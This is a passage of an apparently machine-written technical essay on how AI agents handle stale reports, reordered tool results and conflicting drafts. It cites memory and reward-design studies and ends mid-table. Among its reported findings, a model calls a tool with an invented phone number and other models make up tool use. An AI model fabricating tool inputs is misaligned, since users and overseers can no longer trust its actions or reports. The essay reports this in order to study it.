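Stale input doesn't always spoil the work that follows. Khan took cases in which an agent had read a shared entry too early, gave the agent the later text instead, and checked whether its decision changed. A reviewer's judgement changed in all 43 cases, an engineer's solution in 18 of 33, and an editor's definition in none of 100. The entry had been empty at the first reading in every case, which is an extreme form of staleness. The differences make sense, because a reviewer can't assess a document without its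 text, while the editor's definition didn't depend on the entry.

Limiting the repair can save a lot of work. *CoAgent* describes an agent that creates a new service and copies into it a faulty setting that another agent is about to repair. Under one standard method, the first agent had to discard its work and start again, which took about 29 seconds. When software notified the agent of the repair, the agent corrected only the setting it had copied, and the whole process took 6.4 seconds. Across ten pairs of conflicting tasks, restarting used 83% more tokens than running the agents one after the other, while notifying them used about 15% more. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Without any coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly, but the researchers had picked tasks that were bound to conflict.

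### Why the last report isn't always the best

A report's arrival time depends on when the subagent started, how long it took, and how long the harness held the result. Suppose subagent P reads the code at 10:00 and works for 30 minutes, while Q reads it at 10:20 and works for five. Q's report arrives at 10:25 and P's at 10:30, but P's describes the code as it was 20 minutes before Q read it. If all the subagents read the code at the same moment, their arrival order shows only which took longest.

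In two runs from Async-RBench, the main agent received a later report based on an older version of the material. In the first, a subagent had identified version 2 of a deployment profile as authoritative, but a later report still used version 1. The main agent kept version 2. In the second, a subagent had tested a security fix on old revisions of a repository that had since been rewritten. Its report arrived after the one about the rewrite, so it looked like the newest evidence. The main agent ran its own check on the code it had.

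A report that arrives late can still be correct. In the invoice scenario, the last details to arrive are authoritative, and the agent must revisit a record it has already checked. An agent that ignored every late report would fail there, while one that always followed the latest report would fail with the old shopping-cart offer.

Sometimes two reports disagree and neither is out of date. In a search for a secret in a Git repository, one subagent found nothing in the current files or the reachable history. Another found the secret in an object no longer reachable from any branch. Each was right about the part it had searched, so choosing the later report would have been arbitrary.

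Corrections can arrive out of order too. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that broadcasts a plan, a second that sends a correction, and a third that starts on the original plan before receiving the correction. When the third agent finishes, its message that the plan is complete may be the newest in the conversation, although the others have already corrected that plan.

### When the transcript shows the wrong order

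Even a model's own actions may not have happened in the order its history shows. Khan demonstrated a case of this in June 2026 with LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a model writes several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph's ToolNode component starts them all at once. Each call takes effect when it finishes, but ToolNode lists the results in the order the model wrote the calls.

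Khan asked models to set up a database in five steps: create it, update its structure, load reference data, build a search index, and switch on live traffic. The models made more than one call in 33 turns. The transcript always listed the results in the order of the calls, but in 24 of those turns the calls took effect in a different order. The fastest call took effect first, so live traffic could go to a database that didn't exist yet, and the conversation wouldn't show it.

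The framework and the models' calls were real, but Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so 24 out of 33 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. When all the delays were equal, the order was always right. GPT-4o-mini put several calls into one turn in all 30 trials, Llama 3.2 did so in 3 of 30, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. When Khan changed the software to run the calls one at a time, all 33 turns came out in the right order.

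A model can treat a list of results from one turn as evidence that the actions took place, but not of the order in which they did. The effects may be concurrent under the happened-before relation, because no call waited for another's result. Actions in separate turns are ordered if the model received the first action's result before it requested the second. A message that the first action has started doesn't establish this order, because that action may still be running when the second begins.

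Suppose an agent corrects a timeout in a release note, then saves and publishes the file in the same turn. The transcript shows "saved" and then "published", but the publishing tool may have read the file before the save finished, in which case customers would see the old timeout. The agent should save the note, wait for confirmation, and publish it in the next turn. If its history shows that it made both calls in one turn, it should check the published page before telling anyone that the correction is out.

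### What to do with an incoming report

1. Identify the subject: which file, task or request the report concerns, and how much of it the subagent examined.
2. Find the version that the report rests on and compare it with the current one.
3. Look for the report in a record of those already handled.
4. For each piece of work that might depend on the report, ask whether it still holds.
5. Change only what no longer holds, rerun the checks that this affects, and add the report to the record.

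The main agent's brief should ask the subagent to name the version it read, which makes versions easy to compare. *EA-Graph* (2026), a study of which checked facts survive a change in outside code, calls version history a perfect way to detect changes. In an early round, agents in 19 of 24 sessions compared the new code with the previous version. Agents can't do this when a supplier delivers a plain folder without any history.

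An identifier on each report makes repeats easy to recognise, as an idempotency key does for requests. In one replay from Async-RBench, the second message had the same identifier as the first, so a list of handled identifiers would have been enough to spot the repeat. Matching text is weaker evidence of a repeat, because a second report that all tests pass may come from a new run after the cleanup, which is the result the main agent needs.

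To judge what a change affects, a model should consider each of its own conclusions separately. Anand (2026) tested this in *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, using changes to Python libraries. Each claim was a test that had passed before the change, and rerunning the test showed whether the claim still held. In one example, removing a check from one function changed the software's behaviour, but the claim concerned a different function and was still true.

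Anand asked models either whether a change preserved the software's behaviour or whether a claim still held. A quarter of the claims no longer held. When the cheapest model flagged a claim as broken, it was right 29% of the time if asked about behaviour and 79% if asked about the claim. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 31% and 97%. Showing the models the claim but still asking about behaviour raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, so nearly all of the gain came from changing the question.

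Asking the cheapest model about each claim still found only 72% of the broken ones. A program that records which lines of code each test runs found 87%, but only 41% of the claims it flagged were broken. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) uses a similar record of dependencies to decide which checks to repeat, and its guarantee holds only under stated assumptions about those dependencies. An agent with only a few tests should rerun them. For prose, where there is often nothing to run, asking about each claim is the better option. After Anand had the claims rewritten as ordinary sentences, 71% of the cheapest model's flags were still right.

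The answer won't always be a clear yes or no. According to *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026), a change can leave earlier evidence valid, require someone to carry it over to the new version, make it uncertain, or invalidate it. Suppose the main agent has a release note with the correct timeout of 60 seconds, and the code is now at version 5. It could handle these reports as follows:

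| Incoming report | What it rests on | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Version 4 of the code | Rerun the tests that the cleanup affects, and keep the note |
| "The timeout is 30 seconds" | The settings file before someone changed it to 60 | Leave the note as it is |
| "Upgrade guide finished", with an identifier that is already in the record | The same work as the first message | Do nothing |
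| "The backup command has a new name" | Version 5 of the code | Correct the sentences that use the command, and test the example again |
| "The search function is slow" | No version given | Ask the subagent which version it used, or measure the speed again |

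## What should a model do when the order cannot be settled?

Sometimes an agent has checked everything it can and still doesn't know which version is current. Suppose a release goes out tomorrow, and the shared release note file contains note A, which gives a timeout of 30 seconds. The agent also has note B in its context, which gives 60 seconds. B may be a correction that the agent never saved, or the user may have rejected B and asked for A back. The agent can't open the program's settings, the wording of the notes doesn't show which is current, and compaction has removed the conversation about them.

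The agent can pick the version more likely to be current, or keep both, for example by saving B next to A under another name. It can merge them, ask the user, or stop and leave the file alone. It can also look for a step that works whichever version is current.

Merging works when two writers have made separate additions, but it can't settle the timeout, and it could bring back a sentence that the writer of B cut on purpose.

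An agent that can't tell which of two notes is current can often still find a step that is safe under either order. If one note gives a timeout of 30 seconds and the other gives 60, the agent can write "the program may wait up to 60 seconds before it reports an error", which is true in both cases, though less precise if the real timeout is 30. The agent can also check the upgrade commands that appear in both notes. If it can finish the whole job this way, it doesn't need to find out which note is current.

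### What each choice costs

Suppose, as in the earlier example with clues, that there is an 80% chance that B is current. The table compares four choices, first when wrongly overwriting A does 50 units of harm and then when it does 10. All the numbers are invented.

| Choice | Expected loss if a wrong overwrite does 50 | Expected loss if it does 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite A with B | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
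| Save B separately, with a note to the user | 3 | 3 |
| Ask, and wait for the answer | 5 | 5 |
| Leave A in place and mention nothing | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

The 3 units are for the time the user spends comparing two files, and the 5 are for the interruption and the delay. The last row assumes that publishing an outdated note does 10 units of harm.

In the first case, the agent should save B separately. Overwriting is the worst choice, even though B is probably right. In the second case, overwriting is best, and asking would be more than twice as bad. The best choice changes when a wrong overwrite does 15 units of harm, because 0.2 × 15 = 3.

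The harm might drop from 50 to 10 because the shared folder keeps old versions and anyone can restore A. An agent can often arrange this itself by saving a copy of A before it overwrites the file, but it has no similar way to undo an email to every customer.

The agent's estimate could also be wrong. If the true chance that B is current is only 60%, overwriting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 in the second case, and saving B separately is again better. The losses from saving separately and from asking don't depend on the estimate, so both options are more attractive when the agent has little confidence in it.

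Asking the user works only if the user knows the answer. Suppose the user picks the wrong note 10% of the time and the agent then overwrites the file. In the first case, where asking has a loss of 5 and a wrong overwrite has a loss of 50, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 10, no better than the agent's own guess. People may not remember what "version B" was, so the question should quote the lines that differ.

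### Storing a conflict

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's memory receives two contradictory reports and nothing indicates which is newer or more reliable. In each of 140 cases, two reports gave different locations for a household object. Eight unrelated events followed, and then a check settled where the object was. Qin and Lu asked for the location before and after the check.

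Before the check, a last-write-wins memory confidently gave one location, which was right only by chance. Qin and Lu's own memory software, which can mark a fact as disputed, stored both locations and reported the conflict every time. After the check, its answers were right in 97.9% of cases.

They also tried a plain store that keeps every statement and leaves the model to sort them out. With this store, the model noticed the conflict in 96.4% of cases before the check, but gave the right location in only 57.1% afterwards. It had to reconcile the same statements again for each question, even though one of them had already settled the matter. So besides keeping both versions, the agent has to record which one the answer confirmed.

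A second test measured whether memory software could undo a mistake it had already accepted. The software stored an object's location, a false report replaced it, and a later message withdrew the report without repeating the original location. The software restored the right answer every time if it had kept the old location and a record of what replaced it, but never if it had deleted the old location. Graphiti, an existing memory system, kept the old location but also never restored it, because it has no operation for making a replaced fact current again. So an agent that replaces one fact with another should keep the old fact and record what replaced it.

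Qin and Lu designed both tests to isolate these two abilities, using template sentences and a small model with 4 billion parameters. In ordinary conversations, their software often failed to recognise that two statements concerned the same fact. Comparing two drafts of a release note would raise that problem for every sentence.

### Simple rules and cautious answers

Some conflicts have no later check to settle them. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* contains 541 such cases about invented people. In each, a model receives 8 to 11 memories about a person's situation, six others on related subjects, and a request that leaves out the deciding fact. In one case, a user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim. The written policy calls for an individual filing, but the memories also mention a verbal exception, and nothing shows whether the person who granted it had the authority.

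The researchers tried three simple rules, each on the kind of conflict it seemed to suit:

- In 121 cases, someone's habits kept changing back and forth, and the rule followed the latest memory.
- In 193 cases, a preference depended on circumstances that the request didn't mention, and the rule followed the majority of memories.
- In 227 cases, sources disagreed, and the rule followed a fixed ranking of sources.

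All three rules picked a single answer every time, although the evidence never justified doing so. The majority rule faced a tie in 28% of its cases, and in 71.5% the margin was at most one memory.

The researchers compared these rules with cautious ones. One always asked for more information before recommending anything, and another always listed the alternatives without choosing. Both avoid an unjustified choice, but they don't necessarily explain the conflict, and a user who gets only a question still has no help. A third rule turned cautious when the memories contained opposing words. It detected only 18% of the conflicts, because memories can conflict without obviously contradictory wording.

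Five models also answered without any of these rules, and two other models graded their answers. Asking useful questions was the weakest of five skills for every model. In the cases with changing habits, grades for sticking to the stored facts averaged about 3.5 out of 4, but grades for matching confidence to the evidence were between 0.65 and 1.03, and grades for asking were between 0.65 and 0.69. The models described the person's history accurately and then gave firm advice anyway. The grading favours caution by design, though, so low grades don't prove that users would have been worse off.

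The researchers instead propose that the model choose an action before it writes the answer. It can commit to one answer, give conditional advice, ask, verify, postpone, or suggest a reversible step for the user to try. It should choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. This reasoning is similar to that behind the loss table, but it doesn't use numbers.

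In a test with three of the models, the extra step improved how well their confidence matched the evidence. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers covered fewer of the points that mattered for the decision, so there was little overall gain. Telling a model to think about the right action helps, but the model still needs to be asked a good question.

### Does this make models too hesitant?

An agent that asks about every difference between two drafts would be of little use for long jobs. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives an idea of how much an agent can lose by not deciding. The paper describes CRT, software that chooses between conflicting claims by fixed rules, without a language model. CRT gives each claim a score from 0 to 1, which is the average of three parts:

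- how recent the claim is
- how strong its evidence is
- how reliable its source has been on that subject

CRT does not use an agent's self-reported confidence, because an agent can overstate it. If the scores of the old and new claims differ by less than 0.05, CRT keeps using the old claim and stores the new one as a pending alternative.

The researchers compared CRT with last-write-wins on 495 questions with conflicting answers from the web and on 3,456 artificial cases. They counted a wrong overwrite when the right answer was among the claims but the software chose another one. The paper gives some of these results as percentages, which convert to the following counts:

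| | Web questions: last-write-wins | Web questions: CRT | Artificial cases: last-write-wins | Artificial cases: CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 443 | 102 | 3,337 | 1,995 |
| Right decisions | 170 | 43 | 1,963 | 1,380 |
| Wrong overwrites | 54 | 4 | 777 | 254 |

CRT made far fewer wrong overwrites, partly because it decided fewer cases. Among the cases it decided, the share of wrong overwrites also fell, from 12.2% to 3.9% on the web questions and from 23.3% to 12.7% on the artificial cases. But on the web questions, avoiding 50 wrong overwrites also meant losing 127 right answers.

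Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm each outcome does. On the web questions, CRT left 341 more cases undecided than last-write-wins did. If we count only wrong overwrites and undecided cases, CRT is better when

50 × harm of a wrong overwrite > 341 × harm of an undecided case,

that is, when a wrong overwrite does about seven times as much harm as an undecided case. On the artificial cases, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.6. In the loss table, a wrong overwrite does ten times as much harm as asking in the first case and twice as much in the second. If we treat an undecided case as a question to the user, CRT would be the better policy in the first case and last-write-wins in the second, on both sets of data.

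CRT probably looks less decisive on the web questions than it would elsewhere. The researchers gave every claim there the same recency and reliability, so CRT could score claims only on the evidence, and many scores were tied. But an agent with two undated drafts is in a similar position.

The objection therefore holds for rules that apply the same caution everywhere. Sun and He's checking software had this fault too, adding needless questions to answers when nothing had changed. An agent can avoid much of this by asking only when the answer could change what it does next. If two notes differ in a comma, or in a paragraph that the agent is about to delete, it can continue without asking.

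The model can also collect its questions and ask them together. If each interruption counts as 5 units of disruption, ten separate questions add up to 50, while one message with all ten may count as only a little more than 5. An agent that runs overnight could save both versions of each disputed passage and give the user a short list of choices in the morning.

### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced a new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its aims is good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

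OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Spec's *chain of command* as a way to decide which instructions apply when OpenAI, developers and users want different things. But ranking these parties can't settle a conflict between two messages from the same user when the model doesn't know which came first.

The new version also has a part on context, which explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary titled *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that a model shouldn't let this context override the details of a request. So if a user asks today for a note with a timeout of 60 seconds, the model should write 60, even if it has an old memory of 30 seconds.

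According to Mowshowitz's summary, a model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. The Spec also says that models shouldn't treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. That passage is about requests people may come to regret, such as sending an angry email, but it also fits the two notes well, since a model shouldn't treat an 80% chance that the user approved B as the user's approval.

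The Spec requires models to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. A separate principle, on controlling and communicating side effects, now ranks lower than before, and users can explicitly override it. A user could presumably tell an agent to replace old drafts without asking, which would avoid many questions in a folder that keeps every version.

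Newsroom America reports that, under the Spec, models should also be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. The October 2025 version already listed expressing uncertainty and controlling side effects as ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025).

These rules favour a question or a reversible step over a silent guess, but they leave much to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Two undated notes are a difficult case, because finishing the job and avoiding a mistake require different actions.

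### What to tell the user

A warning such as "some information may be out of date" gives the user nothing to check. A useful message names the difference and what the agent did about it. If the agent has saved B separately, it could write:

> "I found two versions of the release note and can't tell which one you approved. The shared file gives the timeout as 30 seconds and mentions backups. The other version gives 60 seconds and leaves backups out. I haven't changed the shared file, and I saved the other version next to it. Which timeout is right, and should the note mention backups?"

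The user can answer this message in a few words without opening either file. It has separate questions about the timeout and the backups because the right note may combine parts of both versions.

If the folder keeps old versions and the agent has gone ahead with B, a shorter message is enough: "I changed the timeout in the release note to 60 seconds. An older copy has 30, and I couldn't confirm which is current. The previous text is in the file's history." The user doesn't need to reply, but can quickly restore 30 if they know it is right.

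The agent should put the message where the user will read it before relying on the note. A remark in a long log of completed steps is easy to miss, so an uncertain timeout that customers will see belongs near the top of the final report.

If the release is due and nobody has answered, an agent with permission to publish can word the note so that it is true for either timeout. It can then report that it wrote "up to 60 seconds" because the exact value is unconfirmed. If no such wording exists and a mistake would do serious harm, the agent should hold the note back and report which question is blocking it.

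The agent should also leave a note for its later sessions, such as "timeout disputed, 30 in A and 60 in B, user asked, no answer yet". Once the user replies, the agent should replace that note with "timeout is 60, confirmed by the user, A kept as an old version". If both notes remain without dates, a later session may find the dispute and ask the user again.

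## Should models be trained for this, or should software keep the order?

An agent that finds release notes A and B has to infer from hints which came second and whether it was edited from the other. Its harness could have recorded both facts in one line, such as "version 8 of the release note, edited from version 7". Writing this label takes almost no effort when the agent saves the file, but often nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. Concord relied on similar records when it corrected outdated text in the context.

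The argument for training is that models work in many harnesses, some of which record nothing. Even a well-labelled context helps only if the model uses the labels.

### Finding the current version and using it

StaleBench, Murshed's test of memory search, shows that one of these two steps can succeed while the other fails. Picking the later of the two closest search results usually put the current value first, but much of that gain disappeared when a language model had to answer from the five best results without dates. Compared with plain similarity search, GLM-4.6 improved only from 61.1% to 67.7%, and Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 55.8% to 32.9%.

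The outdated statements were still in the context, below the current one. To measure how much harm they did, Murshed compared two kinds of memory software that returned the same statement first for all 468 questions. One had kept the older versions and the other had removed them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Older versions kept, no dates | 32.7 | 68.4 |
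| Older versions kept, with the year of each statement | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Older versions removed, no dates | 98.3 | 97.9 |

Removing the old versions raised accuracy by 65.6 points for Qwen and 29.5 for GLM. Showing the years did almost as much.

Qwen did so badly without dates because it mostly answered with whichever statement came last. Given only the current statement and one outdated one, it was right 85.0% of the time when the current one came last and 31.4% when the current one came first. Order mattered little for GLM, but one outdated statement still lowered its accuracy from 98.7% to about 60%.

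Dates and arrival order are useful only if they are right. Murshed scrambled each of them in turn and measured how often the current statement came first, in percent:

| Rule | Nothing scrambled | Timestamps scrambled | Arrival order scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the later of the two closest results | 92.5 | 48.4 | 92.5 |
| Replace the old statement when a new one arrives | 97.2 | 97.2 | 47.2 |
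| Replace it only if the new one has a later timestamp | 97.2 | 48.8 | 97.2 |

Plain similarity search scored 46.4%, so each rule lost almost all of its advantage when its signal was wrong. Replacing statements on arrival also hides the mistake, because if an old report arrives late and overwrites the current one, the model receives only the outdated statement and nothing that contradicts it.

For files and drafts, a version number that the store assigns at each save avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on clocks or on when a message reaches the model. The harness should also record which version each edit started from.

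The software then has to get the record to the model. In a run with 179 replaced statements, the memory system Graphiti marked 157 statements as out of date, but its default search did not use the marks. Qwen2.5-14B answered 59.3% of the questions correctly from the default search results, and 89.3% when Murshed put the statements that Graphiti listed as valid first. In one case from Chao and colleagues, LightMem had stored a user's move to a new city, but its search ranked the old city first and the new one tenth.

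Marking old versions is safer than having the harness delete them. In Murshed's test, both methods gave the same search accuracy when there was a reliable way to recognise statements about the same fact, although marking needed about twice the storage. Deletion becomes risky when a model decides what to delete. In one design, Qwen2.5-14B could keep, rewrite or delete the stored facts most similar to each new one. It also deleted facts that the new statement didn't concern, and for 13.3% of the facts no version was left in the search results, compared with 1.3% for GLM-4.6.

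### Should code choose the newest version?

Small models sometimes answer from an outdated statement even when explicit version numbers show which one is current. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly when given the current statement and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors across both models, the model gave the outdated value.

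The outdated values were often true in the real world, while the updates were invented. For example, the old statement correctly named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the update named Thomas Kyd. The models may therefore have favored the old values because they matched their training data, in which case the result would overstate the problem for something like a timeout in a release note. It still supports removing or marking old versions, since numbering them wasn't enough.

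An obvious remedy is to let code apply the rule. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this on questions from the same collection. GPT-4o mini received ten search results and either answered directly or first listed every statement that matched the question. In the latter case, either the model or a line of code then picked the statement with the highest number:

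| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest history |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| List the matching statements, and the model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| List the matching statements, and code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

The whole method scored 10.8 points higher than the direct method, but replacing the model with code in the last step added only 2.0 points on average and nothing with the longest history, about 262,000 tokens. Most of the gain therefore came from listing the candidates before choosing one, though some of it may have arisen because the direct method used a different prompt and more randomness. The list usually contained at most two candidates, which made the choice easy.

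For drafts, this suggests that a model should list the versions it can see, with what it knows about each, before deciding which to use. Even a harness without version numbers to sort by can prompt the model for such a list.

The method didn't help in ordinary conversations. On 45 questions about changed facts in long chat histories, it got 26 right, compared with 29 for direct answers. One question was about the previous status, so the newest entry was the wrong answer. Another needed a calculation over an earlier period. Three needed a yes or no, but the software returned the supporting fact instead. Reddy and Challaram conclude that their method suits questions about the current value when every version has an explicit marker and all the versions form a single order. Concurrent drafts don't form a single order, so they don't meet these conditions.

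### When hiding old text helps

Harnesses often hide tool results simply because they are old. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that keeps the results of the last five steps and replaces earlier ones with a placeholder. The model's reasoning and tool calls stay visible, and the model can reopen a hidden page. Zhang and colleagues use "stale" to mean only that a result is old.

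Hiding helped most when a mid-range model had a good search tool. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy rose 11.7 points, from 62.9% to 74.6%. With a poor search tool, most models gained only about 6 points, because there was less useful evidence to find. The strongest systems gained little or got worse. Tongyi-DeepResearch lost 1.1 points on the same benchmark, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 4.8 points on another.

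This seems to be because models mostly ignore old results. Tool results made up more than 85% of the text in the context but received 25.6% of the attention, while the model's own earlier reasoning received 53.7%. Hiding the results left room for more searches, which helped weaker models more than the missing text hurt them. GPT-OSS-120B could already find the useful parts, so hiding results on the first benchmark lost about as many correct answers as it gained.

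None of these tests involved files that change, and the age of a copy is a poor guide to whether such a file is still current. An agent may have read the settings file twenty steps ago and the release note two steps ago. If a colleague has just edited the note, the age-based rule hides the settings file, which is still correct, and keeps the outdated note. A harness that records versions can instead hide a copy when a newer version exists, and leave a placeholder such as "version 7 of the release note, replaced by version 8". The agent can then reopen version 7 if it needs a common ancestor for a merge.

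### Training a model to keep facts current

Software can't give every context a complete record, so it would help if models handled missing or messy records better on their own. Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, measured one part of this ability and then trained a small model on it. The questions came from LongMemEval, a collection of long chats in which users' circumstances change, such as where a friend lives. In one condition, the model saw every relevant session at once. In the other, it read one session at a time and kept notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after each session. It then had to answer from the notes alone. These are the percentages correct on 78 questions:

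| Model | Full context | Limited notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 77 |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly only with the full context and one only with the notes, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger models were much better at reading the full history, but the limit on notes still lowered GPT-5.4's score by 15 points.

Longer histories made the problem worse. On 25 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% with about two sessions to 28% with about 48. Accuracy stayed at 28% when the model had 24 times as much space for notes. The notes changed, but the model got four more questions right and missed four it had answered correctly before.

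Many of these errors came from missing facts rather than outdated ones. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel, because the fact had dropped out of its notes. A harness that keeps the full log and lets the model search it might avoid much of this loss without training. Supersede deliberately prevents models from going back to earlier sessions, so it measures how well they maintain notes when nothing else is available.

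For training, Patel used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Supersede's reward is

reward = C − λS,

where C is 1 if the answer gives the current value and 0 otherwise, S is 1 if the answer gives an old value, and λ sets how heavily an old value counts. In the published run, Patel used only C, so an outdated answer scored the same as no answer.

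The model, Qwen2.5-3B, has 3 billion parameters. It trained on 2,000 invented histories of six to eight sessions, and Patel tested it on the 78 real questions. The training method, *GRPO*, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The average training reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. After 175 steps, nearly all attempts in each group succeeded, so there was no difference left to learn from and training stopped by itself. The model answered 7 of the real questions correctly before training, 7 after 100 steps, 10 after 150, and 13 after 175.

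That is a rise from 9.0% to 16.7% on conversations unlike the invented ones. But it comes from one run, and a difference of six questions in a sample of 78 could be partly luck. Patel points to the steady rise over the last two measurements as evidence of real learning, but this adds only a little support because both measurements come from the same run. The trained model also still failed on 65 of the 78 questions. Training for this may work, but the resulting model is not reliable enough to keep track of drafts.

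### The last-mention shortcut

The invented histories have a weakness that matters more for reordered drafts. Leading models answered every question correctly when they saw such a history in full. Patel attributes this to a *last-mention* scan, in which the model finds the last statement about the subject and gives its value. In one history, a Mazda is followed by "it's a Kia now" and later by "I switched to a Lexus now". The last car mentioned is the current one, as in any history whose updates appear in order.

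Models probably take this shortcut readily. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports signs that 14 models track stated facts by the order in which the text mentions them.

If the harness shuffles the three statements about cars at random, the shortcut is right only a third of the time. The wording helps a little, since "I got myself a Mazda" sounds like the first of the three. But either of the others could be the latest, so a careful reader should ask whether the user now drives the Kia or the Lexus. In another history, the user says "I recently settled in Chicago" and later "I moved again; I'm in Atlanta now". The word "again" suggests that Atlanta came second, even if the sentences appear in reverse.

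In Supersede's training, a model can earn the full reward without noticing such details, by replacing its note whenever a new value arrives. That rule's search accuracy fell from 97.2% to 47.2% when Murshed scrambled the arrival order. The trained model may have learned something better, but the histories couldn't show the difference.

The last value in a text can be out of date even when the text is in the right order. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used records that give a file's state and later mention only that it has switched. When the last written state was current, Qwen3-8B's answers without written reasoning separated the two states almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. When the state had switched since then, the score was 0.28, so the model tended to give the old state. The same problem arises when a user writes "undo that last change", because the last draft in the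 text is then no longer the current one.

### A training design for reordered copies

The following design is a proposal whose parts rest on separate studies of related problems. The examples would come from harness logs, which contain real drafts and the order in which they were written. The examples should include drafts that a user rejected or restored, and drafts that two subagents wrote in parallel.

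1. Put the copies in random positions, so that the last one is no more likely to be current than any other.
2. Build matched cases that differ in one detail. In one, a reviewer's comment quotes a sentence found only in note A, and note B answers the comment, which shows that B came later. In the other, the comment quotes a sentence that both notes share and fits either order.
3. Let the model check, by reading the source or asking the user.
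4. Reward correct answers, and give credit for a check only when the case can't be settled without one.

Training only on cases with random positions could teach a model to ignore position. That would make it worse at ordinary work, because later messages replace earlier ones in most conversations. Some training cases should therefore keep the true order and state that the harness guarantees it. Others should contain wrong dates, since models often fail to notice them.

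*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent for matched cases. It tested Qwen3-8B on pairs of situations that differed in one condition. When the model had everything it needed, it chose the right tool 97% to 98% of the time. When a required value was missing, the model mentioned the gap in its reasoning in 95% of cases but asked the user in only 65%. In one case, it concluded that it should ask for a phone number, then called the tool with an invented one. A model may similarly notice that two drafts conflict and still not ask the user about it.

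Lu and colleagues then made training cases by changing one condition at a time in recorded conversations. They removed a value only the user could supply, a result the model could look up, or the necessary tool. Unnecessary calls reduced the reward. They also compared how well each word of a response fitted the actual situation with how well it fitted the matched counterpart, and trained the model to favour words that fitted the actual one better.

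Qwen3-8B's accuracy on tasks with several turns rose from 45.5% to 55.2%. Part of the gain came from the new training cases. With the same simple reward, training on them reached 51.9%, compared with 47.2% for the original data. But on a test where no tool was available, the rate of made-up tool use fell only from 59.8% to 56.1%.

Cheng and colleagues had more success training a narrower skill. After training, their small models' decisions about whether to look something up again were much closer to people's. Those models had timestamps, whereas a model with undated drafts has to judge how strong the clues are.

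### Choosing the rewards

The size of the penalties decides how sure a model must be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −2, and a check −0.2, and that the check ends the training case. If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2.

This is greater than −0.2 when p is above 0.6, so the model should answer if it is more than 60% sure and check otherwise. If a wrong answer earns −9 instead, the expected reward is 10p − 9, and the threshold rises to 88%.

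In the earlier example with clues, the chance that note A came first was 80%. If the penalty for a wrong answer is −2, answering has an expected reward of 0.4, so the model should answer. If the penalty is −9, the expected reward of answering is −1, so the model should check. The milder penalty suits a draft in a folder that keeps old versions, and the harsher one suits an email to every customer.

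*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the same calculation for models that can decline to answer and receive a reward of 0. The threshold is then λ / (1 + λ) for a penalty of λ, or 67% for a penalty of 2.

The thresholds change if the model can answer after checking. If the check always reveals the truth, the model scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Answering without checking is then better only above 93% confidence with a penalty of −2, and above 98% with −9. A designer who overlooks this would get a model that checks far more often than intended. To restore the 60% threshold, each check would have to subtract 1.2 instead of 0.2.

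Now suppose that half the cases have a clue that settles the order and half have two equally likely versions. With the rewards of +1, −2 and −0.2, and checks that end the case, four strategies would score as follows on average:

| Strategy | With a deciding clue | Without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the copy that appears last | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always check | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
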